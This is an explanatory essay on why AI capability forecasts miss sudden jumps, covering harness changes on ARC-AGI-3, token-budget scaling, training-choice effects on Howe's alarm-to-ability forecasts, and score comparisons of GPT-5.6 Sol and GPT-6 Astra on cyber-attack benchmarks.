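Forecasts usually assume that the next model will differ from the last one mainly in size or general ability, but scores can also jump suddenly when the software around the model changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a test made up of puzzle games. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI changed the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. The new harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories so that it could continue.

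No trend fitted to the leaderboard would have predicted this, because the model had not changed. But an evaluator could have discovered the ability without waiting for a new release, by trying the other settings on the same day she recorded the low score. This kind of surprise is therefore partly a failure of elicitation.

Larger token budgets are a more predictable source of improvement. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on the two ranges rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used during a run, with no sign of a plateau. Evaluators can measure that slope while every run still fails and use it to estimate performance with a tenfold larger budget, though the estimate would be wrong if the model reached a step where extra tokens didn't help.

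Further training is harder to account for. AISI notes that the later version of Mythos Preview changed its estimates without a new model release. Snell and colleagues tested only models that differed in size and amount of training data. They doubt that a threshold measured on such models would hold for one trained differently, such as by imitating a stronger model.

Howe's forecasts were sensitive even to routine training choices. Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the amount of data per step made it 2.35 times as long. A rule that assumed a fixed delay, which had been correct in 19 of 20 new runs, would have predicted the ability much too early. Howe replaced the delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which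 the alarm came. The new rule was correct in all five runs at another learning rate.

### From one test to another

Irregular has also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on hacking tasks of its own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether they can carry out a complete attack. Put next to AISI's result, they show how much the apparent size of an improvement depends on the test:

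| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

On most of Irregular's tests, the success rate roughly doubled, as we would expect from collections of tasks of mixed difficulty. Zero Energy is a single task, so the same underlying improvement can take its success rate from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Sol's 27% on CyScenarioBench also suggested that its zero on Zero Energy did not reflect a general inability to carry out long attacks.

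But an evaluator could not have used these scores to predict which tasks would be solved first. Sol scored zero on both Zero Energy and the elite tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time but still solved none of the elite tasks. An evaluator who took the rise on CyScenarioBench as a sign of imminent success would have been right about Zero Energy and wrong about the elite tasks. Even the difficulty labels are unreliable for a particular model, since Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

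Time horizons have the same limitation. At the rate AISI estimated in February, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes on shorter hacking tasks would take about 29 months to reach 20 hours, the estimated human time for The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones about six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview succeeded in only 30% of its runs and had 40 times as many tokens as AISI allows on the shorter tasks. For the same reasons, evaluators should not use a trend in 80% horizons to predict when a first success will come. It can come long before a model is reliable, and may come with a token budget that the trend doesn't cover.
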